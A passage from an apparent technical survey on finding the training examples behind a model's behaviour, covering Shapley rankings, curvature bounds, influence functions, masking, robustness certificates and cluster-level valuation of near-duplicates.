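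Tian and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews and recognise paraphrases. Shapley selection improved as they added more wrong labels, though their own method, NASH, still performed better.

### The fitting-residual test

An auditor can check whether a utility is close to a monotone transform of an additive one. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proposes a test that reuses the measurements from estimating Shapley values, so it needs no further training runs:

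1. Collect the subsets S whose utilities v(S) are already known, and set some of them aside.
2. Fit a function of the form f(w₀ + Σ w(i)) to the rest, with f restricted so that it never decreases.
3. Use the fitted function to predict the utilities of the subsets set aside, and divide the mean squared error by the variance of v(S).

The result is the normalised fitting residual, which is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a function that does no better than always predicting the average. In the experiments, f was a small neural network, with 32,000 subsets used for fitting and 8,000 for testing.

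The experiments used 200 versions of each dataset, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped, and selections of 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples. Selections tended to be better when the residual was lower, but their quality varied widely when it was high. This variation is consistent with the theory, because a ranking can also succeed with utilities outside this class.

The test is most reliable for comparing datasets from the same domain that differ in quality. It is less reliable across domains, so no general cut-off separates a safe residual from an unsafe one. An auditor could use the test to compare several versions of one fine-tuning set, but could not apply a threshold from experiments on wind measurements to chatbot answers.

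A theorem in the same work links the residual to the stability of the utility. Let S be a random subset, and let S′ be a copy of S in which each example's inclusion is redrawn with probability 1 − ρ. If c is the correlation between v(S) and v(S′), the best possible residual is at most (1 − c)/(1 − ρ²). This bound gives little reassurance because c can never exceed ρ, which keeps the bound above one half even for a perfectly additive utility with a residual of zero.

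The test can also miss severe redundancy. In the earlier dataset, 9,000 copies cause 90% of the misbehaviour and 100 unique examples cause 0.1% each. Nearly every random subset contains at least one copy, so its utility is 0.90 plus 0.001 for each unique example. An additive function fits this with a residual close to zero, yet the ten examples with the highest Shapley values together cause only 1% of the misbehaviour.

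A more direct check is to train one model on the k selected examples and a few others on random sets of the same size, then compare their misbehaviour. This would expose the failure here, because almost any random set of ten would reach at least 90%. The check works only if fine-tuning on k examples has a measurable effect.

### Curvature

If the order of the examples changes with context, but only to a limited extent, a ranking may still come reasonably close to the best set. Curvature, written κ, measures this for utilities that are monotone and submodular, meaning that they have diminishing returns:

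κ = 1 − min over i of [v(N) − v(N ∖ {i})] / v({i})

The curvature κ is the largest share of its stand-alone utility that any example loses when all the others are present. The share lost is 1 minus the ratio of the example's leave-one-out value to its utility alone, with the ratio set to 1 if the utility alone is zero. For an additive utility, κ is 0. Suppose that p and q from the three-example case make up the whole training set. The contribution of p falls from 0.30 to 0.18, a loss of 40%, and that of q falls from 0.24 to 0.12, a loss of 50%, so κ is 0.5.

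When κ is below 1, an example's contribution to any set is at least 1 − κ times its stand-alone contribution. Scores computed once are then rough guides to what an example will add later. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* shows that each pick from a leave-one-out ranking adds at least 1 − κ of what the best available pick would add. For a Shapley ranking the share is (1 − κ)², because the score can be too high for one example and too low for another. Putting these shares into the proof of the greedy guarantee gives the following lower limits, as fractions of the best possible utility:

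- Leave-one-out: 1 − e^−(1−κ)
- Shapley: 1 − e^−(1−κ)²

Both formulas give 63% when κ is 0, although the rankings are then optimal. Chi and colleagues prove a limit of (1 − κ)² for all semivalues. This limit is correctly 100% at κ = 0 and is always at least as high as the Shapley limit above.

Ranking by leave-one-out values gives a still better guarantee, that the top-k list has at least 1 − κ times the utility of the best set of k examples. By diminishing returns, the list's utility is at least the sum of its members' leave-one-out values. That sum is at least as large as the corresponding sum for any other k examples, including the best set. The best set's leave-one-out values add up to at least 1 − κ times the sum of its members' stand-alone utilities, and the sum of those stand-alone utilities is at least the utility of the best set.

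| Curvature κ | Leave-one-out: 1 − e^−(1−κ) | Leave-one-out: 1 − κ | Shapley: 1 − e^−(1−κ)² | Shapley: (1 − κ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 80% | 47% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% | 22% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The higher figures for leave-one-out do not make it the better ranking, because they are only lower limits on performance.

In the nine-example case, a copy from A has a utility of 0.60 alone and a leave-one-out value of zero, so κ is 1 and every formula in the table gives zero. One pair of exact copies anywhere in the data has the same effect, provided that a copy has nonzero utility alone. Real fine-tuning sets often contain such pairs, so their guarantee is often zero. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* therefore recommends removing near-duplicates before scoring.

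A ranking can work even when curvature is 1, as in the example with a ceiling of 0.6, where κ = 1 and the Shapley ranking is optimal. Chi and colleagues similarly regard their limit as more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success. Curvature is also hard to measure. It takes 2n + 1 training runs, and n of them fine-tune on a single example, which may have no measurable effect. If diminishing returns can be violated by up to ε, the guarantees weaken by an amount proportional to kε, as the greedy guarantee does.

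### How far rankings fall short in practice

Chi and colleagues compared rankings by existing scores with the best possible order for adding the examples, defined as the one with the highest utility averaged over all list lengths. They found this order by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the full dataset and records the best next example for every smaller set. This requires the utility of every subset, so they used training sets of only 20 examples, which have about a million subsets. They trained logistic regression models on eight datasets, with 20 trials on each.

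On every dataset, the best of nine existing methods had a lower average accuracy than the optimal order. The shortfall ranged from 8.39% of the optimal accuracy on a synthetic dataset, where random selection was the best existing method, to 23.76% on a set of news articles, where the Shapley ranking was the best.

This gap comes from the way the existing methods calculate their scores, and some of it is due to limited computation, since each method could use at most 1,000 training runs. Giving each example a single score causes none of the gap, because the optimal order is itself a ranking, and numbering the examples by their place in it would give scores that reproduce it.

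To study redundancy, Chi and colleagues took a three-class dataset and moved each example's features towards the average of its neighbours in the same class. The Shapley ranking's mean accuracy fell from 73.8% with no averaging to 59.5% with full averaging, which made members of a class nearly interchangeable. Beta Shapley fell from 70.6% to 59.7% and Banzhaf from 72.0% to 59.0%. The direction of these changes agrees with the curvature bounds, although the experiment did not measure curvature. Averaging also removes information from the training data, so accuracy might have fallen somewhat under any selection method.

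They also tested directly whether accuracy behaves like an additive utility. They fitted an additive function to the accuracy of models trained on random subsets and compared it with a coverage function. The coverage function counts a test case as covered if a selected example with the same label is close enough. Its mean squared error was 0.019, against 0.089 for the additive function. With 50 or 100 training examples in each of the eight datasets, greedy selection on the coverage function reached an average accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 70.6% for Shapley rankings and 69.8% for random selection. With 500 training examples, the difference almost disappeared, at 82.8% for coverage and 82.0% for Shapley.

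In a larger test, Chi and colleagues selected 10,000 of 200,000 instructions for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, aiming to cover 100 sample questions from the target benchmark. Greedy selection covered all the questions within five picks, so a one-time ranking by similarity to the questions supplied nearly the whole list. The resulting models averaged 63.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 62.8% after random selection. Another similarity ranking, based on a different text representation, reached 62.9%.

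## Finding the set whose removal changes the model most

The k examples that would produce the most misbehaviour on their own are often not the best k to delete, because removing a behaviour may require deleting every copy of an answer.

### The removal game

The removal effect can itself serve as a utility. The players are still the training examples, but a set S now earns whatever its deletion changes:

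g(S) = v(N) − v(N ∖ S)

Suppose the auditor has already decided to delete S and considers deleting i as well. The extra effect is

g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) = v(N ∖ S) − v(N ∖ (S ∪ {i}))

Deleting example i lowers v by i's marginal contribution to the other examples that remain. If v has diminishing returns, this contribution stays the same or grows as the auditor deletes more of the other examples. The removal game therefore has increasing returns.

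Greedy selection loses its 63% guarantee in this game. The proof requires each member of the best set to add no more to a larger set than to a smaller one, but here each adds at least as much to the larger set. No lower percentage can be guaranteed either. Suppose six copies of one answer cause 90% of the misbehaviour, ten unique examples cause 1% each, and k = 6. Deleting a single copy changes nothing, so greedy selection deletes six unique examples and removes 6% of the misbehaviour. Deleting the six copies would remove 90%. If the unique examples had weaker effects, the ratio of greedy selection's reduction to the best possible reduction could be arbitrarily close to zero.

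However, g has the same Shapley values as v. If the auditor deletes the examples one by one in some order, deleting i loses what i adds to the examples after it, since the earlier ones are already gone. In the reverse order, those same examples come before i, so i makes the same marginal contribution under v. The Shapley value averages over all orders, which include the reverse of each order, so the two averages are equal.

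One ranking therefore has to answer two different questions: which k examples would reproduce the most misbehaviour, and which k would take the most away. In the nine-example case with k = 3, the Shapley ranking finds the best set to delete but not the best set for reproducing the behaviour. As a guide to deletion, its results for other budgets are mixed:

| Examples deleted (k) | Largest possible fall in misbehaviour | Fall after deleting the top k Shapley values |
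|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With k = 6, the ranking deletes C, both copies from B and three copies from A. The three copies left in A still cause the group's whole effect, so deleting the other three changes nothing. Deleting all six copies from A would lower the rate by 0.60. Greedy selection does no better than the ranking. After it deletes C, no single deletion changes the rate, so it has to choose the next example at random. It lowers the rate by 0.40 about 79% of the time and by 0.15 otherwise.

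Splitting credit among copies misleads an auditor who reads examples, but it helps one who deletes them. When any one copy has the same effect as its whole group, each copy's Shapley value w/m is the group's effect divided by the number of deletions needed to remove it. Ranking by effect per deletion is a sensible way to choose k deletions, but it goes wrong when they run out partway through the last group. An auditor who knows the groups can correct for this by discarding those with more than k copies, then comparing the ranking's list with the most harmful single group and deleting whichever has the larger effect. This achieves at least half the largest possible effect.

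No selection method can help if the budget is smaller than the group. In the earlier dataset with 9,000 copies of the main cause, the best ten deletions lower the rate by only 1%.

### Influence functions and leverage

Influence functions estimate g without a training run for every set. Give every training example a weight of 1 in the training loss, lower the weight of example i slightly, and work out how fast the trained parameters move. Extending that movement in a straight line to a weight of zero gives an estimate of what deleting i would do. For a set S, the estimated change in the parameters is

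Σ over i in S of H⁻¹ g(i)

where g(i) is the gradient of example i's loss at the trained parameters and H, the Hessian, describes how the total training loss curves around them. Multiplying by the gradient of the measured behaviour turns this into an estimated change in behaviour. The measure has to vary smoothly with the parameters, so an auditor would use something like the log-probability of a harmful answer instead of a yes-or-no judgement.

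The estimated effect of removing a set is the sum of the estimates for its members, so the set of k examples with the largest estimated effect is the k examples with the highest individual estimates. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, count this additivity among the main things users want from an attribution method, because it reduces the search for a set to sorting. But it also assumes that examples don't interact.

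Hu and colleagues study how influence estimates go wrong in linear regression, where exact formulas give the effect of deleting any set. An example's leverage, h, measures from 0 to 1 how strongly the model's prediction at that example depends on the example's own label. Unusual examples have high leverage. The true effect of deleting one example is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h, so the influence function always underestimates the effect, by the largest factor for the examples with the highest leverage.

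Take a straight line fitted by least squares to five points, and suppose someone wants to raise its prediction at x = 0, which is −1, by deleting points:

| Point deleted | Leverage | Influence estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| (0, 0) | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | −0.48 | −0.69 |
| (2, −6) | 0.6 | 0.44 | 1.10 |

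The estimates put the points in the right order here, but Hu and colleagues prove that they can get the order wrong, so that an influence ranking misses even the single most influential example. They also point out that the method gives no information about some quantities, such as the training loss. The trained parameters minimise that loss, so its gradient there is zero, and every example gets an influence of zero on it.

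### Cancellation and amplification

In linear regression, dividing by 1 − h corrects the individual effects with little extra computation. Ranking examples by these exact effects can still give the wrong set, and Hu and colleagues identify two reasons.

Cancellation means that deleting a set of points changes the prediction less than deleting only some of them. In the five-point case, the two largest individual effects belong to (2, −6) and (−2, 1) and add up to 1.50. Deleting both points raises the prediction by only 1.00, less than the 1.10 from deleting (2, −6) alone. This happens because (2, −6) tilts the line so that its left end passes above (−2, 1), which then pulls the line down. Once (2, −6) is deleted, the line passes below (−2, 1), which pulls it up instead.

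Because the effects of deletions can cancel, an auditor with a budget of k examples may change the model more by removing fewer than k. Hu and colleagues allow this by looking for the best set of at most k examples, whereas *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) defines the most influential set as having exactly k.

Amplification is the opposite: a set does more than the sum of its members' individual effects. Hu and colleagues derive how much more for c identical copies, each with leverage h:

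(effect of deleting all c copies) / (effect of deleting one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

The ratio is greater than c whenever there are at least two copies and h is positive, and it grows without limit as ch approaches 1. With c = 4 and h = 0.2, the ratio is 4 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 16.

The simplest linear regression, which predicts the average of its training labels, shows where the 16 comes from. If the labels are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, the average is 8 and each example has a leverage of 1/5. Deleting one 10 lowers the average to 7.5, a change of 0.5. Deleting all four lowers it to 0, a change of 8, which is 16 times as large. Deleting the four one at a time lowers the average by 0.50, 0.83, 1.67 and 5.00, because each remaining copy has more weight as the others are removed. The influence estimate for the whole group is 1.6, and the sum of the exact individual effects is 2.

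This can also happen in large datasets. Each example usually has tiny leverage, but for a group the relevant quantity is the product ch. If 9,000 copies have a leverage of 0.0001 each, deleting all of them has about 90,000 times the effect of deleting one, which is ten times the sum of the individual effects. Group A in the nine-example case is an extreme version, where deleting one of the six copies has no effect but deleting all six has the full effect.

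Amplification makes a ranking misleading when clusters differ in leverage. Suppose there are two clusters of four copies each, with a leverage of 0.05 per copy in the first and 0.2 per copy in the second. Deleting one copy has an effect of 3 in the first cluster and 1 in the second, but deleting all four has an effect of 14.25 in the first and 16 in the second. Choosing the top four copies by individual effect therefore removes the first cluster, although removing the second would change the model more.

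### Deleting and refitting one example at a time

In the removal game, greedy selection refits the model and measures again after every deletion. (Hu and colleagues call a top-k ranking "greedy" and this procedure "adaptive greedy".)

The second measurement takes account of the first deletion, which helps when effects cancel. In the five-point case, greedy selection deletes (2, −6) and refits. Deleting (−2, 1) would now lower the prediction, so it deletes (−1, 0) instead. The total change is 1.21, compared with 1.00 for the ranking's pair. For k = 2, Hu and colleagues consider a setting where only two examples have labels off the true line. They prove that greedy selection finds the best pair if deleting either of these examples has a positive effect, the two cancel, and the more influential one belongs to that pair.

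The last condition fails in the five-point case. The best pair to delete is (−2, 1) and (−1, 0), which raises the prediction by 2.00, although deleting each alone raises it by only 0.40 and 0.11. With both gone, no point on the left holds the line down. Greedy selection cannot find this pair because it first deletes (2, −6) and never reverses a choice. It fails in the two-cluster case for the same reason. Its first deletion comes from the wrong cluster, and the three deletions left cannot remove all four copies in the other.

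Hu and colleagues also compared greedy selection with a ranking on three real datasets. They used linear regression to predict the strength of concrete, logistic regression to tell two types of waveform apart, and a small neural network to recognise 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. For each of 50 test cases per dataset, each method chose k training examples, and the researchers retrained the model without them to measure the change in the prediction. On all three datasets and for every k, greedy selection had a larger average effect than the ranking and did better on more of the test cases.

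In an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples with two opposing clusters of 50, the two methods performed similarly until k reached 50, then diverged sharply. At that point one cluster was gone, and greedy selection could take its absence into account.

These experiments show that refitting improves on a single ranking, but they do not measure how close either method comes to the best set. Refitting is also slow. The MNIST experiment took about 28 hours with k = 50, even though, to save time, the experimenters deleted five examples per step, estimated their effects with influence functions and continued training from the previous model.

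A general guarantee for greedy selection is unlikely even in linear regression. Hu and colleagues examine an approximation that includes interactions between pairs of examples. This approximation has diminishing returns only if no two examples amplify each other's effect. If the label errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that no pair does so is at most 1 in 2^(n/2) for n examples, which is less than one in 10¹⁵ for 100 examples.

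### Masking and the data-dropping test

Statisticians have long known a form of this problem as masking, where one outlier hides the effect of another. If two outliers are close together, deleting either one barely moves the fitted line because the other holds it in place, so both look harmless when their effects are measured individually. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, trace the usual remedy to a 1980 textbook by David Belsley, Edwin Kuh and Roy Welsch, who proposed removing outliers one at a time and refitting. In 1984, Brian Gray and Robert Ling proposed finding such groups by using the pairwise counterpart of leverage, which measures how much the prediction at one example depends on the label of another.

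Hu and colleagues point out that a set is influential with respect to a chosen quantity, whereas an outlier is unusual whatever the question. Auditors need to search for influential sets rather than outliers, because an ordinary example can still contribute to a particular misbehaviour.

In 2020 Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager turned the search into a test for empirical research: could deleting a very small share of the data, by default at most 1%, reverse a study's conclusion? Their method works as follows:

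1. Fit the model and compute each example's influence on the quantity behind the conclusion, such as a regression coefficient.
2. Take the examples with the largest influence in the chosen direction, up to the limit.
3. Add up their influences to predict whether the conclusion would change.
4. Delete them and refit to check the prediction.

In a well-known trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households), removing 15 particular households out of more than 16,500 reversed the sign of the result and made it statistically significant.

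An auditor could similarly ask whether deleting at most k examples can bring a misbehaviour rate below a given level. Refitting the model without a chosen set settles the question if the rate falls below that level. Otherwise the question stays open, because another set of the same size might still work.

Huang and colleagues set out to find realistic data in which this happens. They fitted linear regressions in which deleting about 1% of the examples or less reverses the sign of a coefficient, then checked whether each method finds such a set. The table compares a ranking by influence, a ranking by exact individual effects and greedy selection with exact effects:

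| Data | Deletions that reverse the sign | Coefficient before and after | Influence ranking | Exact ranking | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | about 1, about −1 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Small distant group with a shifted trend | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52, −0.99 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Small distant group, little variation in the rest | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40, −1.04 | fails | fails | succeeds |
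| Activity of two genes in mouse cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536, −0.003 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| House prices and pool size | 3 of 340 | 207.78, −6.66 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Measurements of sparrows | 1 of about 130 | −0.69, 0.40 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The first row shows the leverage problem again. The outlier, at x = y = 1,000,000, pulls the line so close to itself that almost no error remains at that point. Its influence is therefore nearly zero, and the influence ranking selects an ordinary point for deletion instead. Ranking by exact individual effects corrects this but fails in the next four rows, where the examples that matter form a group and mask one another. In the gene data, deleting up to 656 examples by either ranking did not reverse the sign, although deleting 172 well-chosen examples does.

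The first three datasets are artificial. Huang and colleagues also sampled the house and sparrow data so that one to three examples would make up about 1% of each sample. They report that both rankings also fail on the full house data, at an even smaller share of deletions. In all the failures, the influential examples had extreme leverage, and they note that a simple plot would have revealed them. An audit of a language model lacks this check, since nobody can plot its training data against two axes.

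Greedy selection was the only approach that passed every test, and it was still fast. On 75,000 examples with 50 variables, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the influence ranking and about an hour for one of the methods based on mathematical optimisation. But these times rely on formulas that update a linear regression after each deletion, and no such formulas exist for fine-tuning a language model.

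### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins correct the underestimation but still estimate a set's effect by summing the scores of its members. They score each example with a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss without that example instead of that of the full loss. In logistic regression, this means dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, suitably defined.

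Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, using logistic regression on features fixed in advance. They deleted random sets and sets of similar examples, from 0.1% to 5% of the training data, and compared the predicted changes with the actual changes after refitting. They found that the rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, whereas ordinary influence functions usually predicted too small a change. In the cat-versus-dog task, ordinary influence functions also ranked the sets incorrectly.

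The improvement is largest when the model has many parameters relative to the number of examples, because deleting one example can then change the curvature noticeably. With much more data or strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the parameters small), the two estimates nearly agree.

Rescaling does not solve amplification or cancellation. In linear regression, the rescaled ranking is the same as the ranking by exact individual effects, which missed the groups in Huang and colleagues' data. The error bound assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated ways, which is plausible for random examples in high dimensions but false for near-copies. For the four copies with leverage 0.2, the bound covers deletions of at most two examples. When all four are deleted, the rescaled estimate of the change is 2, but the true change is 8.

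There is therefore good evidence that rescaled scores predict the effects of typical sets, but an auditor is looking for the set with the largest effect, which is rarely typical. Hu and colleagues raise a similar concern about the Linear Datamodeling Score, a common benchmark for attribution methods. It compares summed scores for subsets of the data with the behaviour of models trained on those subsets, so a method may score well because the benchmark itself treats effects as additive.

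### Exact search for one coefficient

For a single regression coefficient, it is possible to find the best set exactly. *Finding Most Influential Sets* first subtracts from the outcome and from the variable of interest whatever the other variables predict. Let x(i) be what remains of the variable for example i, and r(i) the error of the fitted line there. Deleting S then lowers the coefficient by

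[Σ over i in S of x(i)·r(i)] / [Σ over i not in S of x(i)²]

The numerator is additive. The denominator shrinks with every deletion, and this produces amplification. The algorithm deals with the ratio through a sequence of rankings:

1. Start with η = 0.
2. Give each example the score x(i)·r(i) + η·x(i)² and take the k highest.
3. Compute the actual effect of deleting those k examples, and make it the new η.
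4. Repeat until the list stops changing.

The first round reproduces the influence ranking. Later rounds add credit for examples whose deletion shrinks the denominator, in proportion to η, the effect achieved so far. If any set has an effect larger than η, the next round finds an improvement, so the final list is the best possible. A top-k ranking can therefore find the best set to delete, provided the scores depend on what else the auditor deletes.

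The method takes about three rounds in practice, and it chose 100,000 examples out of a million in less than 0.2 seconds. It matched exhaustive search on every small simulated dataset, with more than 10,000 datasets per design, while greedy selection sometimes missed the best set.

The same work applied the method to seven microcredit trials. In two of them, deleting one observation reverses the sign of the estimated effect, and 15 deletions are enough to reverse it in all seven. Greedy selection usually changed the estimate by close to the largest possible amount, but often by deleting different examples from those in the best set. In a trial from Mongolia, the best set for lowering the estimate changed abruptly at a certain size. Greedy selection could not drop examples it had already selected, so it continued to fall short of the best set, and the gap grew as k increased.

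This result is consistent with greedy selection passing every test by Huang and colleagues. They count a method as successful if it finds any sufficiently small set that reverses the conclusion, and they argue that an analyst would worry about three decisive examples almost as much as about two. A near-best set is likewise enough for an auditor who only wants to remove the behaviour. An auditor who wants to identify which examples caused it has more reason to worry, because two sets with almost equal effects can have few members in common. *Finding Most Influential Sets* notes that even the members of the exact set may be contaminated or may reflect a genuine pattern, and that telling these apart takes knowledge of the subject.

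### Proving that no small set suffices

A small set of examples whose removal changes the outcome may still exist even if a search fails to find one. A developer who wants to claim that a model's good behaviour does not depend on a few examples would need a certificate, which is a proof that removing any k or fewer examples leaves the outcome unchanged.

Certificates are hard to obtain even for linear regression. Huang and colleagues cite a result by Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi that deciding the question exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found that standard optimisation techniques largely outperformed earlier methods with few variables, but that ruling out small decisive sets remained a bottleneck with three or more variables.

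*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) computes bounds instead of an exact answer. Its algorithm, ACRE, splits the effect of deleting a set into the additive influence estimate and a remainder that contains the interactions. A ranking gives the largest possible additive part, and ACRE then bounds the remainder for any set of size k. Together, these give an upper bound on the effect of every such set without trying them one by one. The bound is valid for any dataset, but it is close to the true maximum only when the data are well behaved.

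Categorical variables, such as country, cause problems for this approach. If a country has only a few examples, deleting all of them leaves the regression with no information about that country, and the bound on the remainder fails. A second algorithm, OHARE, treats categories separately.

Rubinstein and Hopkins applied OHARE to 14 regressions from three economic studies. One study uses satellite images of night-time lights to test whether dictatorships overstate their economic growth. It has 3,895 observations and 209 variables. Earlier methods had found a set of 110 observations, or 2.8%, whose removal reverses the sign of the main coefficient. Using OHARE, Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that at least 29 must be removed to reverse it. In one regression from a study of cash transfers, the smallest known set has 5 observations and the certified minimum is also 5, so the answer is exact. In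 the other 13 regressions, the smallest known set is between 1.2 and 3.8 times the certified minimum.

Either the search missed a smaller set or the certificate is too conservative, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone. The method is also far from being able to audit a language model. It stores three tables with an entry for every pair of examples, which limits it to about 30,000 examples on an ordinary server. Goodfire's 378,000 preference pairs would need more than three terabytes. An auditor could compute a certificate for a linear model fitted to a smaller dataset's embeddings, but it would hold only for that linear model, not for the language model that produced the embeddings.

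## Valuing groups of near-duplicates instead of single examples

Near-duplicates split the credit for their shared effect, so the simplest fix is to credit the whole group. The auditor sorts the training examples into clusters of near-duplicates, calculates one Shapley value for each cluster as if it were a single example, and ranks the clusters.

In the nine-example case, clusters A, B and C have values of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, which is the right order of importance. Valuing clusters also takes less computation, since three clusters form only seven non-empty sets, while nine examples form 511. The clusters' effects do not overlap, so the utility is additive over clusters and the curvature falls from 1 to 0. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* recommends valuing clusters for this reason, and suggests that whole data sources could also serve as groups.

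### Spending the budget on clusters

An auditor who wants to read the examples takes one from each cluster, starting with the highest-valued cluster. With k = 3, this covers every cause in the nine-example case and reaches a utility of 1.00. If the budget is larger than the number of clusters, the auditor can use the remainder to read more examples from the top clusters and see how they vary.

For removal, the auditor has to delete whole clusters, and each member counts as one deletion. Ranking the clusters by value per deletion would only reproduce the single-example Shapley values and the old list. A better method is to find the combination of clusters with the highest total value and at most k members. That combination is A alone for k = 6, A and C for k = 7, and A and B for k = 8.

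This is the knapsack problem, which a standard algorithm solves exactly by finding the best total for every budget up to k. In the nine-example case, it finds the best deletion at every budget. If the clusters' effects overlap, their values no longer simply add up, and the auditor has to retrain the model to check the result.

### The game between groups and the Owen value

Suppose the clusters G₁, …, Gₘ together contain every training example exactly once. In the game between groups, the players are the clusters, and a set R of clusters has the utility of a model trained on all their members:

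v̄(R) = v(Q), where Q is the union of the clusters in R

A cluster's value is its marginal contribution averaged over all m! orders of the clusters.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) replaces each cluster with a representative before training. The representative can be a single copy, a fixed number of members, or all the members with training weights that sum to a fixed total. The aim is to stop data sellers from gaining influence by submitting copies. An auditor, however, has a reason to keep every member at full weight, because six copies may have changed the model more than one would.

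To divide a cluster's value among its members, one can use the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. It divides the total utility between the groups first, then divides each group's share within the group. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the calculation is the same as for the Shapley value, except that it uses only the orders in which the members of each group directly follow one another. For an example i in a group G of s members, this gives

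ω(i) = Σ over R, Σ over T of [r!(m − r − 1)!/m!] · [t!(s − t − 1)!/s!] · [v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T)]

Here R is a set of r other groups, Q contains all their examples, and T is a set of t other members of G. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the other groups as joining "all or nothing", while the members of G join one at a time. The Owen value equals the Shapley value if every example is its own group or if all examples are in one group.

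The Owen values in a group add up to the group's value in the game between groups. In the nine-example case, each copy in A gets 0.60/6 = 0.10, the same as its Shapley value, so a top-k ranking of examples by Owen value would fail in the same way as before. The auditor should rank the groups first and use Owen values only to compare examples within the top groups.

### Adding up single-example values

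In the nine-example case, the Shapley values of the single examples also add up to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 within the three clusters, so an auditor who already has those values can value the clusters without further training runs.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, argue for this sum on grounds of fairness. They prove that it is the only group value that satisfies group versions of Shapley's four axioms and does not depend on how the rest of the data is grouped. Values from the game between groups do depend on that grouping. If each further example adds less than the last, and this decline itself slows down, splitting a group in two raises its expected total value, which a data seller could exploit by registering shell companies.

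However, the sum can mislead when an effect depends on more than one cluster. Suppose a model misbehaves only if its training data contain example x and at least one of three copies of y. Deleting either x or all three copies of y stops the misbehaviour, so the game between groups gives each cluster 1/2. The single-example values are 3/4 for x and 1/12 for each copy of y, so the y cluster adds up to only 1/4. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) uses the same utility to argue against adding up values. If one owner holds y once and another holds it twice, the sum gives the second owner twice as much, although the extra copy has no effect.

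For an audit, the game between groups describes this case better, because both clusters are equally necessary. But it depends on the clusters being right, while the sums are still correct sums of Shapley values however the auditor draws the groups.

### What grouping does to cost and accuracy

*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network, the explainer, to predict how much each training image contributed to a model's prediction on a new image. It tries two ways of grouping 100 training images that belong to ten classes of ten. To value an image, the first treats each member of that image's class as a separate player and each other class as a single player, which makes 19 players. This follows the idea of the Owen value, though the formula weights the combinations of players as an ordinary Shapley value does. The second treats every class as a single player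 and divides the class's value equally among its members.

To test the values, they deleted the highest-ranked training images, retrained, and measured the loss on the new image. A higher loss means that the deleted images mattered more. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Version | Players | Time to train the explainer | Loss after deleting 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 100 | 4,324 s | 3.33 | 4.52 | 10.21 |
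| Own class separate, others grouped | 19 | 396 s | 1.41 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Every class one player | 10 | 259 s | 1.95 | 6.87 | 7.90 |

Part of the saving comes from stopping each training run early, which the grouped versions also do. Early stopping without groups took 1,120 seconds.

The coarsest grouping did best when the experimenters deleted 10% of the images, which is the size of exactly one class. Because images in the same class have equal values, the whole class is likely to be deleted at once, leaving the model with few or no examples of a class it has to recognise. The version without groups did better at 5% and 20%. The experiment was small, and the classes were known in advance, whereas an auditor has to find the clusters.

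Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *From Points to Coalitions*, arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, value the coarse ones first and pass the values down to finer ones. They report valuation up to 100 times faster and accuracy up to five percentage points higher. But grouping saves computation only if there are far fewer clusters than examples. Burnat and Davidson point out that when most examples are unique, clustering only adds computation.

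*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) groups examples for influence functions and similar gradient-based scores. It computes one gradient per group instead of one per example, which made the methods up to 10 to 50 times faster. Deleting the top-ranked examples hurt accuracy about as much with groups of 64 as with single examples. However, this kind of grouping doesn't repair the ranking, because a group's influence score is still the sum of its members' scores. Six redundant copies that each score zero also score zero as a group.

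*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) divides the set that the auditor wants to delete into clusters, then fits the weights of the clusters' contributions jointly to bring their sum closer to a nonlinear estimate of the set's effect.

### How copying shifts credit between sources

Copies can mislead an auditor who wants to know which data source is responsible for a behaviour. Suppose two owners supply the same data, and either owner's data is enough to cause the whole effect. Each owner gets 1/2 of the credit. If the first owner submits a second copy as a separate player, its share rises to 2/3, although the model has not changed.

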